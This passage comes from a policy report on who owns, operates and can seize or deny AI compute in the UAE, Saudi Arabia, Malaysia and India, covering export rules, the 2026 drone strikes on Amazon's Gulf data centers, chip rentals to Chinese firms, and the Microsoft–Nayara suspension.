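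G42 would also be more useful to such a group than a property firm. Its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud computing, so it employs people who run large clusters of American chips. OpenAI and Oracle could withhold their credentials, and OpenAI could withhold its models, but G42's engineers could try to rebuild the cluster and run open-weight models on it. They would have more of the necessary skills than an army unit or a local construction company. How quickly they succeeded would depend on how OpenAI and Oracle configure the machines.

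Recording G42 only as a private Emirati company would leave out who controls it and what public offices that person holds, which are more informative here than its legal form.

Sheikh Tahnoon's combination of roles also affects how the two governments bargain, because he can offer military cooperation as a national security official and receive chips as a company chairman. He and G42's executives travelled to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to ask for chips, according to Semafor. The Next Web cites a Wall Street Journal report that he approached the White House directly after the Iran war began. The Commerce Department then gave the UAE's "key role" in American operations against Iran as one reason for the July rule.

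Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, before the chip approvals. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and no authority has found improper conduct. The allegation still matters for attribution, because treating the Gulf clusters as American on the grounds that the United States licenses the chips assumes that American officials would withhold a licence when national security required it.

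### Amazon's data centers and the March 2026 strikes

Amazon's cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain come closest to being American compute on foreign soil, because an American company owns the servers, runs them and sells access to them. Iran's attacks on March 1, 2026, made most of that control irrelevant within hours.

A cloud region usually consists of several availability zones, separate data centers or groups of data centers that back each other up. Amazon's UAE region has three. At about 4:30 p.m. local time, what Amazon first described as "objects" struck one zone and started a fire. Local fire departments shut off power to the building and its generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon later confirmed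 that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that a drone landing near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged it. Water from the fire suppression caused further damage.

Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept working, but Amazon said in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* that some services there were affected because they depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones at once made the usual recovery plans fail. Zones protect customers against a local fire or power failure, but to guard against the loss of a whole region, customers have to arrange their own copies elsewhere.

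The outage lasted much longer than a normal cloud failure:

| Date in 2026 | State of Amazon's Gulf regions |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones damage two sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain |
| Late March | Drone activity disrupts the Bahrain region again |
| April 30 | Neither region can support customers' applications, and Amazon has suspended billing |
| September 15 | Amazon says it can't restore one UAE zone; the Bahrain region is effectively offline |

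It is unclear whether a drone hit a Bahrain site directly in late March, according to *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* (The Nation Thailand, 2026). Amazon advised customers there to move their work to other regions. At the end of April, it expected repairs to take several more months, according to *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (Tech Newsday, 2026). In September, Amazon said it could not restore the resources and data hosted only in the first zone that the drones hit, as quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). Customers in both countries who had no copies elsewhere lost their data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

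These strikes are the clearest evidence so far that a data center's location matters, regardless of who owns and runs it. Amazon's administrators in other countries still had their credentials, but they had few working machines left to manage. After March 1, crediting the damaged machines to the United States, the UAE or Bahrain would have overstated that country's compute.

The outage is also relevant to a domestic takeover because host-country fire departments cut the power to an American company's data center, including its backup supply, on the day of the attack. They had good reasons to do so, and Amazon worked with the local authorities throughout, but officials with worse motives would have the same access.

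### Plans for the campus after the strikes

Stargate UAE faces the same danger. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

Emirati officials are revising the 5-gigawatt plan, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with some extra protection against air attack. The rest would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and they may put facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.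 G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously.

Spreading the campus out would make it harder for an enemy to destroy and for a small group to seize, since the group would have to hold several sites at once. But it would make the campus less suitable for a single very large training run, which needs its chips close together. Air defences run by the UAE's armed forces would have a different drawback for an American operator, because Emirati soldiers would be stationed around machines that OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to control.

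Brookings doubts that any of these measures can reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. It also notes that a host state can't guarantee the physical safety of compute in a negotiated agreement. If enough frontier training moved to the Gulf, the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend it.

### Humain, the state-backed owner

Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's prime minister and effective ruler, launched the company in May 2025 and chairs both it and the fund. As in Abu Dhabi, a senior state official heads the company, but in Saudi Arabia the state's ownership is explicit.

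The company plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in the kingdom and says it is on schedule despite the war. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that the company intended to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers from Saudi and foreign investors. With the same compute per gigawatt as OpenAI's Abilene campus, 6 gigawatts would support about 7.4 million H100e. The 35,000 chips that the US government approved in November 2025 would supply 1% to 2.5% of that.

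Humain therefore needs many more American licences, and it has less favourable terms than its Emirati rival. Saudi Arabia is not in the country group that the UAE joined in July, and the rule's list of approved recipients covers only the UAE.

Humain wants to sell cloud services, its own AI models, and space for other companies' machines. Where it runs the machines itself, the owner, the operator and the host state would all be Saudi, and only the chip vendor and the export authority would be American. A Saudi faction that controlled the company could probably get both the power to deny and the power to use there from one set of managers. Humain has also announced projects with American partners, including Amazon and xAI, and control at those sites would depend on who holds the credentials. An analyst should therefore classify each site separately.

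### American capacity or Emirati leverage

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the capacity stays American because American companies operate it. At Stargate UAE, American companies would run the machines and decide what they compute, and they could lock out a customer from abroad. G42 also needs the US government's permission to keep growing. To keep its access to chips, the company has given up Huawei, accepted Microsoft's audits and discussed American monitoring and even ownership. These large concessions suggest that the United States has had real power over G42.

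Brookings sets out the opposing argument that host states may gain leverage over American decisions if a significant part of the American AI industry comes to depend on sites abroad. They could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the cost of moving would make it hard to undo. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, but considers that degree of concentration unlikely for data centers.

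The UAE would also have leverage beyond the site itself. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, sovereign investors and energy companies, and that funds from the region are discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that relied on Abu Dhabi for a cluster, customers and capital would have much to lose by locking out G42, even if its engineers could do so quickly. The UAE would be dependent too. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, so a cut-off could disrupt the country's administration.

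Recent events give some support to the Brookings argument. In October 2025 the Commerce Department left G42 out of the first round of licences. Nine months later a rule allowed G42 and the UAE's armed forces to buy advanced chips without a licence. G42's security measures may have satisfied American officials, but the rule also cites the UAE's help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States.

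The US government's leverage over G42 is probably strongest now, because seven eighths of Stargate UAE's planned compute is due in later phases. That leverage will weaken as chips arrive, since the Commerce Department can refuse further deliveries but can't easily recover chips already in Abu Dhabi. By 2028, G42 could have a gigawatt of installed hardware with several years of useful life left, and OpenAI could have more compute in Abu Dhabi than it had worldwide in 2025.

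G42's approval expires in April 2027, which will test both arguments. If G42 sells a majority stake to American companies that then choose its managers, Washington will have used export controls to change who owns an Emirati national champion. If the Commerce Department extends the approval in return for a holding company in Delaware, the change will be mostly on paper, and Sheikh Tahnoon will still control the site.

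## Who controls the AI compute in Malaysia?

Several kinds of company control the AI compute in Malaysia, and none dominates as G42 does in Abu Dhabi. American cloud companies run their own cloud regions, developers with Singaporean, Chinese or private equity parents rent out server halls, and a few Malaysian firms own both buildings and chips. Chinese companies rent an unknown share of the machines, and these tenants don't show up in a count by location or ownership.

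### How much capacity there is

Johor, the southern state next to Singapore, is the center of Malaysia's data center boom. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. These are approved projects, and only 55 were operating that month, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

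The 23,500 megawatts also look far too high compared with approved investment. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) puts approved data center investment from 2021 to mid-2026 at 385.7 billion ringgit, or $92 billion. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 2.4 gigawatts of AI data centers with their chips, or 7.7 gigawatts of buildings without servers. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) reports that the market researcher Arizton puts the pipeline for all of Southeast Asia at only 6 gigawatts, about four times the region's current operating capacity.

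The gap may exist partly because operators reserve electricity they don't expect to need soon. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators do this to lock in the price, since the profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power.

The official figures also include ordinary data centers. If all 2.4 gigawatts held chips as densely as OpenAI's Abilene campus, Malaysia would have about 3 million H100e. The true figure today must be far lower, because many of the approved sites haven't been built yet and others do ordinary cloud work.

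### Who holds it

Amazon opened a Malaysian cloud region in 2024 and Microsoft opened one in 2025. In such regions, the American company owns the servers and holds the credentials, as Amazon does in Bahrain. The research house Kenanga estimates that American hyperscalers could move 36% of their overseas capacity back to the United States, and that this would affect about 10% of Malaysia's pipeline. Dividing 10% by 36% implies that these companies account for roughly 28% of the pipeline.

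Developers such as DayOne offer colocation, so their tenants usually bring the chips. DayOne is headquartered in Singapore, but it began as the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS, which kept a minority stake. *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that banks have now lent it 30 billion ringgit for Johor. AirTrunk, an Australian developer that a group led by the American private equity firm Blackstone bought in 2024, also has a campus in Johor. In both cases, the parent's nationality is weak evidence of who uses the machines.

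The best-known Malaysian owner is YTL, a conglomerate with a data center park in Johor. It rents space to other firms and runs its own Nvidia chips. A domestic faction would find YTL's own machines much easier to use than Amazon's, because YTL is a Malaysian operator.

Investment statistics are not enough to determine each country's share of the AI compute in Malaysia. In the first nine months of 2026, American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment in Malaysia, and Chinese and Singaporean investors for about 38 billion each. These totals cover every industry, and a Chinese company that invests through a Singaporean subsidiary may count as Singaporean.

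### Renting chips that could not be imported

American export controls have kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China since 2022. In Malaysia, the controls depended on the buyer. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy restricted chips for a data center in Johor. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go. But a Malaysian or Singaporean company could buy the chips and rent them to the Chinese company. As recently as April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted, subject to limits on the end use and checks against sanctions lists.

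A January 2026 rule loosened the ban on imports by setting conditions for licensing some chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). Among other conditions, a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States. Renting compute abroad avoids these conditions and gives access to chips that the rule doesn't cover.

The best-known account of the practice comes from the Wall Street Journal. As Fortune (2025) recounts, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. TechRadar's *No AI GPU, no problem* says four engineers carried 15 drives each, with 4.8 petabytes of data in total. That total may be too high, because it implies 80 terabytes per drive, more than twice the capacity of the largest ordinary hard disks at the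 time. If it is right, sending the data over a 10-gigabit connection would have taken more than six weeks.

No restricted chip crossed a border in this account, so customs records could not have revealed the arrangement. The tenant's paperwork would not have helped much either, because an analyst who looked up the tenant would have found a Malaysian firm. According to Fudzilla, which relays the Journal's report, the Chinese developer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia tightened its audits, the Malaysian data center insisted on a locally registered customer, and the developer set up a company in Kuala Lumpur with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

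Reports of much larger tenancies followed. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips at a YTL data center in Johor on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to a New York Times report that Tan cites. If the report is right, this one tenancy could belong to four countries:

| What the analyst goes by | Country credited |
|---|---|
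| Location | Malaysia |
| Building owner (YTL) | Malaysia |
| Operator (Speedmatrix), by place of registration | Malaysia |
| Operator, by headquarters of its parent (Megaspeed) | Singapore |
| User (Alibaba) | China |
| Chip vendor (Nvidia) | United States |

Speedmatrix presumably owns the chips too, in which case the owner row has the same two answers as the operator row. Only the user row shows that a Chinese company was benefiting.

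Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much of Malaysia's compute Chinese companies rent. The former project manager said that operators may have earmarked half of their reserved electricity for Chinese clients. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, after the Megaspeed scandal broke, bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled. Both statements concern future projects, and lenders may also have paused deals that had no Chinese tenant until they understood the new rules. The statements suggest that Chinese demand is a large part of the boom, but they don't show how much of the compute now running Chinese companies rent.

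### Chips and owners that are hard to trace

Even the location of some chips is uncertain. Epoch AI found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports. It considers this pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Two countries' trade records can differ for innocent reasons. Customs officials often record imports by where the goods were made, so China could record a server assembled in Malaysia and shipped through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia records it as an export to Singapore. But a sixfold difference is hard to explain this way, and sellers have a motive to mislabel restricted AI servers.

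Based on Epoch AI's cost figures for a modern site, servers and networking cost about $21,000 per H100e. At that price, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 150,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling into China. Smugglers probably got fewer than 150,000, because computing power cost more in 2024 and restricted chips sell at a premium. An analyst who subtracted Malaysia's recorded exports from its imports would wrongly count these chips as still in Malaysia.

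Megaspeed is a harder case, because both its chips and its owners are in question. Press reports have called it Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted $4.6 billion of imports by the company from 2022 to 2025. At $21,000 per H100e, that would buy about 220,000 H100e, nearly as many as the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold. C4ADS also traced a network of "ultimate beneficial owners", the people who ultimately control or profit from a company, and concluded that they may have ties to China.

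C4ADS has not shown that the Chinese government or a Chinese company controls Megaspeed, and the company denies allegations that it helped evade export controls. If its true owners were Chinese, an ownership count should credit its chips to China instead of Singapore. American officials also suspect that Megaspeed resold some of the chips to buyers in China, in which case those chips would no longer be in Southeast Asia.

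C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.5% of the gap in the server trade records. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips explicitly named in documents.

Governments disagree about which country these companies belong to. On November 24, 2026, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its trade blacklist and listed three of them under Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry replied that only two were Malaysian. The third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian subsidiary, according to Tan.

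### What Malaysia's government can do

Malaysia's strongest powers over AI compute concern the data center site. State governments control land, so Johor can refuse planning permission, while the federal government sets electricity policy and approves investments. *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that data centers could use about 40% of the state's electricity by 2035. An AI data center can't easily find the power it needs elsewhere at short notice. Local opposition may also push officials to use these powers. Residents protested against a data center complex in southern Johor in 2026, the first such protests in the country, according to *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026).

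Malaysian authorities can stop a data center by refusing it power or water, but doing so doesn't reveal who is using it. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export or re-export advanced American AI chips from Malaysia. The rule doesn't cover customers in China who use chips in Johor remotely.

When reporters asked about Speedmatrix on November 12, 2026, Johari said he "cannot see what law" would allow an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Six days later, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, though Johari said the government had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On November 24, the ministry said it would advise every operator not to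 host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies.

Johari wants a new law under which applicants would disclose who operates a data center, where it is and how many AI chips they are bringing in. Malaysia would then have a register of chips by location and operator, which few countries have. As Johari described it, the law would not require applicants to disclose who rents the chips, so Speedmatrix could appear in the register without any mention of Alibaba.

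Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports that officials would compare electricity use with the declared number of chips, and would charge operators for capacity they reserve but don't use. The charge should make the 23,500-megawatt figure more realistic. The power check is weaker, because a chip's electricity use varies with its workload. If an operator declared 10,000 chips and secretly sold 1,000, its electricity use might fall by a tenth, but a slow month could cause the same drop, so inspectors would have to count the chips on site.

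### What Washington can do about remote users

The US government tried to close the rental loophole with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Two parts of the rule matter for Malaysia.

One part requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. Amazon can therefore keep adding chips to its Malaysian cloud region, while YTL needs American permission for each new shipment.

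The other part applies worldwide and attributes compute according to who uses the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence under export law if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

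"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's rated speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A modern AI data center can run that many chips on less than one megawatt. The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of linked data centers that work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's chips across connected halls. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. That would work for running models but would be a poor way to train a large one.

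The rule therefore affects remote users through their suppliers. The US government cannot directly cut off Alibaba's access to a machine in Johor and can only penalise the companies that supply or run it. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". As with G42, this threat weakens once an operator has all the chips it needs, although being blacklisted would make support and spare parts harder to get.

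It is also unclear how far Washington can apply the rule to chips already in use. Under guidance from earlier in 2026, legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using installed chips, according to *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*. Morrison Foerster calls some of the new rule's assertions about past rentals significant but contestable.

Two other weaknesses in the rule could let much Chinese use continue. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, and an inspector can't easily tell from outside whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a language model. It also depends on what the supplier knows about the customer's ultimate parent, and a front company like the one in Kuala Lumpur is set up to hide that parent. To discourage governments from tolerating evasion, the Commerce Department says it may impose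 import restrictions or further licensing rules on countries that do.

The exemption for American companies should increase their share of Malaysia's compute by ownership and by operation, since their competitors now face delays. But in November President Trump announced that he would restrict American companies from building data centers abroad, which could have the opposite effect. The details remain unsettled, and Kenanga thinks American companies are unlikely to withdraw from Malaysia completely, partly because some customers need servers nearby and the United States is short of electricity.

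### Is Malaysia an "AI landlord"?

Critics in Malaysia argue that the country provides land, water and electricity for other people's AI but gets little of that AI for itself. In Aliran's *Is Malaysia an AI nation or just another AI landlord?* (2026), the activist Kua Kia Soong says that countries advance by gaining knowledge, training their own experts, investing in research and creating their own products and intellectual property. A country can host rented data halls without doing any of these things.

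The costs of a data center support his argument. According to Epoch AI, servers and networks account for more than two thirds of the investment, and most of that money goes to foreign chip companies. If a foreign tenant brings its own chips, the Malaysian side owns at most the building and the land, and its income depends on foreign demand. The danger of that position became clear in November 2026. Within two weeks of Johari saying he saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, his ministry was preparing to tell Malaysian companies to refuse certain tenants that Washington had blacklisted.

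Officials reply that so much computing power will help create high-value jobs, an argument that The Star's *AI economy* (2026) treats with some doubt. Hosting data centers can bring in money from construction contracts, electricity sales and taxes, whoever controls the chips. It can also build skills. YTL learned to run large clusters partly by working with Nvidia, and has used its own chips to develop ILMU, a language model for Malay. Both would have been harder in a country with no data centers.

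Both sides would need to know how much of the compute Malaysians can use, but no public figure exists. The officials' case is strongest at YTL's own cluster, where local engineers run the machines and local companies can rent them. It is weakest where a foreign developer leases a whole hall to a foreign tenant for years, because the only Malaysians involved may be the maintenance staff. The government could change this by requiring sites to reserve some chips for local users as a condition of new power connections. It has more bargaining power before a site gets electricity than after the tenant moves in.

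## Who controls the AI compute in India?

American companies and Indian conglomerates are building some of India's biggest AI data centers together. The Indian partners will supply most of the land, power and network connections, and the American companies will probably own the chips and decide what runs on them. The two largest of these projects are not due to open until 2028. Most of the AI chips already running in India are in the cloud regions of American companies and the data centers of Indian providers, some of which rent out chips at government-subsidized prices.

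Domestic firms have a bigger role in India than in Malaysia. Reliance Industries, one of the partners, had revenue of $124 billion in its last financial year and owns India's largest mobile network. In one well-documented case in India, a foreign technology company cut off an important local customer, then reversed the decision within days.

### Google in Visakhapatnam

Google plans to spend $15 billion on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in the southeastern state of Andhra Pradesh. The hub will have three campuses, and its first phase is due to open in 2028 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*). The state's chief minister, N. Chandrababu Naidu, has set the opening for August 15 that year (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). Excavators were still clearing forest and farmland in October 2026 (The New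 Indian Express, 2026, *Google faces backlash against India data centre*).

Google's main partner is AdaniConneX, which is planning campuses as part of a development of about 1 gigawatt, according to The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). The Indian conglomerate Adani owns half of AdaniConneX. The other half belongs to EdgeConneX, an American data center company owned by a fund of the Swedish investment firm EQT. Attributing the buildings to the home countries of their owner's ultimate parents would therefore split them between India and Sweden.

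In late 2025, the state government allotted about 480 acres for the project to another Adani company at the request of Google's Indian subsidiary. Google and Adani plan to invest together in power lines, renewable energy and storage. The telecoms company Airtel is building fibre networks and a landing station for undersea cables.

None of the partners has said who will own the chips. Google normally buys its own servers and runs them through its own control plane, and will presumably do the same in Visakhapatnam.

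It is unclear from Google's $15 billion budget who pays for what. With as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's campus in Abilene, a gigawatt would hold about 1.24 million H100e. That would cost $38 billion by Epoch AI's figures, two and a half times Google's budget. Even if Adani paid for all the buildings, $15 billion would buy less than 60% of the servers and networks. Google may pay less than these figures for its own TPUs, and the $15 billion may cover only the first part of the gigawatt.

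### Meta in Jamnagar

In June 2026, Meta and Reliance announced a smaller project at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat. Reliance will build a 168-megawatt data center within two years, and Meta will lease it, with an option to expand. At Abilene's density, the site would hold about 208,000 H100e.

Reliance will do much more than a normal landlord. According to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026), the company will design and build the site, supply renewable power and network connections, manage the utilities and provide "fully managed operational services". Meta (2026) says it will pay the full cost of the energy and water.

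"Fully managed operational services" could mean that Reliance's staff only look after the building, or that they also repair and replace the servers. Staff who repair servers could easily shut them down or remove them, but wouldn't need the credentials used to control what the servers compute. Meta says the site will support its products and AI work, so it will presumably keep those credentials, but neither company has published the terms.

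| Role | Google in Visakhapatnam | Meta in Jamnagar |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Adani, allotted by the state | Presumably Reliance |
| Building | Presumably AdaniConneX | Reliance |
| Power supply | Adani and Google, with the grid | Reliance |
| Network links | Airtel and Google | Reliance and Meta |
| Chip owner | Undisclosed, presumably Google | Undisclosed, presumably Meta |
| Operator of the machines | Presumably Google | Presumably Meta, with some work by Reliance |
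| User | Google and its customers | Meta |

The Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar sites would both count as Indian by location and probably as American by chip ownership and operation. They differ in how many Indian companies could interrupt the work. In Visakhapatnam, Adani will have access to the buildings and Airtel to much of the fibre. In Jamnagar, Reliance will control the building, the power and most of the network, so a government that wanted to isolate the site would need only Reliance's cooperation.

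### Foreign companies' own cloud regions

Amazon opened a cloud region in Mumbai in 2016 and another in Hyderabad in 2022. Microsoft has had regions in Pune, Chennai and Mumbai since 2015, and said in December 2025 that a larger one in Hyderabad would open in mid-2026. The regions opened by 2022 are older than the AI boom and mostly do ordinary cloud work. Neither company publishes how many AI chips its Indian regions contain.

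As in Malaysia, the American company runs its own servers in these regions, even where it rents the building. Microsoft also has two Azure regions in data centers owned by Jio, Reliance's telecoms and digital business. A register of buildings would list those regions under Reliance, though they run Microsoft's software.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion at the time) over five years. Part of the money subsidizes the use of AI chips by Indian startups, researchers and public bodies. The government invites companies to offer chips at an hourly price, rather than buying a large cluster itself. Users apply for time on these chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill.

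The companies include Yotta, E2E Networks, Tata Communications and Jio. They own or lease the chips, keep them in their own or rented data centers, and hold the administrative credentials. The government influences who uses the chips by deciding which applicants get the subsidy, but it would have to ask a provider to suspend a customer or reassign a machine. The largest early allocation was 4,096 H100s for Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru that trains models for Indian languages.

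By early 2026 the providers had committed about 38,000 chips, and the government said it would add 20,000 more. If the average chip were as fast as an H100, the 38,000 would be about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or less than a fifth of what Meta's site could hold. Fewer may be running, because providers can win a place in the scheme before they install all the chips they have offered.

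| Arrangement | Running | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Google with Adani and Airtel | None | About 1 gigawatt, first phase in 2028 |
| Meta with Reliance | None reported | 168 megawatts by mid-2028 |
| Microsoft's cloud regions | At least three cities, AI chips undisclosed | $17.5 billion of investment from 2026 to 2029 |
| Amazon's cloud regions | Mumbai and Hyderabad, AI chips undisclosed | $12.7 billion of investment by 2030 |
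| IndiaAI Mission | Up to 38,000 chips | 20,000 more chips |

The government owns some compute outright. A state research body, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, builds and runs supercomputers, though they are small by commercial AI standards. The IndiaAI Mission has also planned a secure cluster of 3,000 advanced chips for "sovereign and strategic" uses. If civil servants or soldiers ran that cluster, whoever controlled their ministry could both use it and deny others access. The cluster would be far too small to train a frontier model, but it could run existing open-weight models for a government.

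### What Indian policy asks for

Indian governments have long wanted data centers on Indian soil. Richardson and colleagues note that the draft data center policy of 2020 stressed hosting them in India to protect national interests. Some rules are binding. Since 2018, the central bank has required companies to store data on Indian payments only in India, and cloud companies that serve government departments must keep the data in the country.

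These rules bring machines within reach of Indian police and courts but don't require an Indian operator, so a bank can comply by using Amazon's data centers in Mumbai. The Information Technology Act lets the government order whoever is in charge of a computer to give access or help decrypt information. Like the American and Chinese laws on data abroad, it mainly covers obtaining data and doesn't clearly let the government run its own programs on the machine. The government has more power over telecom networks, which the Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets it temporarily take over in a public emergency. If it took over Airtel's and Jio's networks, it could cut off a data center without entering the site.

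The February 2026 budget added a tax incentive. Foreign companies had worried that using a data center in India could make some of their worldwide cloud income taxable there. The government proposed to exempt that income until 2047 if the company serves its foreign customers from an Indian data center. Sales to customers in India have to go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as usual.

The budget bill also set a condition that an Indian company must own and operate the data center, and the foreign cloud company may not own or operate its physical infrastructure. The Indian company can be the local subsidiary of a foreign group, so this condition does not ensure Indian control. The budget provided for such cases by setting a standard profit margin of 15% on costs for a data center company that is related to its foreign customer.

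An American cloud group could therefore qualify by putting the site into an Indian subsidiary while still directing the machines from Seattle. India's share of compute would rise if compute were counted by the owner's place of incorporation, but not if it were counted by the ultimate parent's. The government has bargaining power because the tax authorities could withdraw a benefit worth billions of dollars, but this doesn't give it access to the control plane.

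Domestic operators still hold a sizeable share of the Indian market. India was among the countries where Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Their data end in 2024, before Google and Meta announced their sites, so the American share has probably grown since then.

### How Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy

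Nayara Energy runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and about 7% of the country's filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and that stake was the main reason the European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025, as WorldECR (2025) reports. The EU in effect attributed an Indian company to Russia by ownership, though its refinery and most of its staff were in India.

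Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging, and the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara said it couldn't reach its own data or tools despite "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

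Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an urgent order against Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, arguing that the suspension broke their contract and had no basis in Indian law. On July 28 the court issued a notice formally requiring Microsoft to respond. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the next hearing. Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that Nayara then withdrew its petition, and that the judge left it free to return to court if the problem recurred.

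The court never ruled on whether Microsoft had to obey the sanctions. Nayara presented the outcome as a victory in court, and the timing suggests that the case had some effect. Microsoft emphasized its commitment to its customers in India and said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025). Microsoft's lawyers may have concluded that the sanctions allowed the service, or its managers may have worried about other Indian customers. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

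The refinery cut its output that month, but mainly for other reasons. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. By late September, Nayara was recovering with government support and workarounds, including help from Indian banks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sanction-Hit Indian Refiner Nayara Is Clawing Its Way Back* (2025).

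### Why SAP held out for longer

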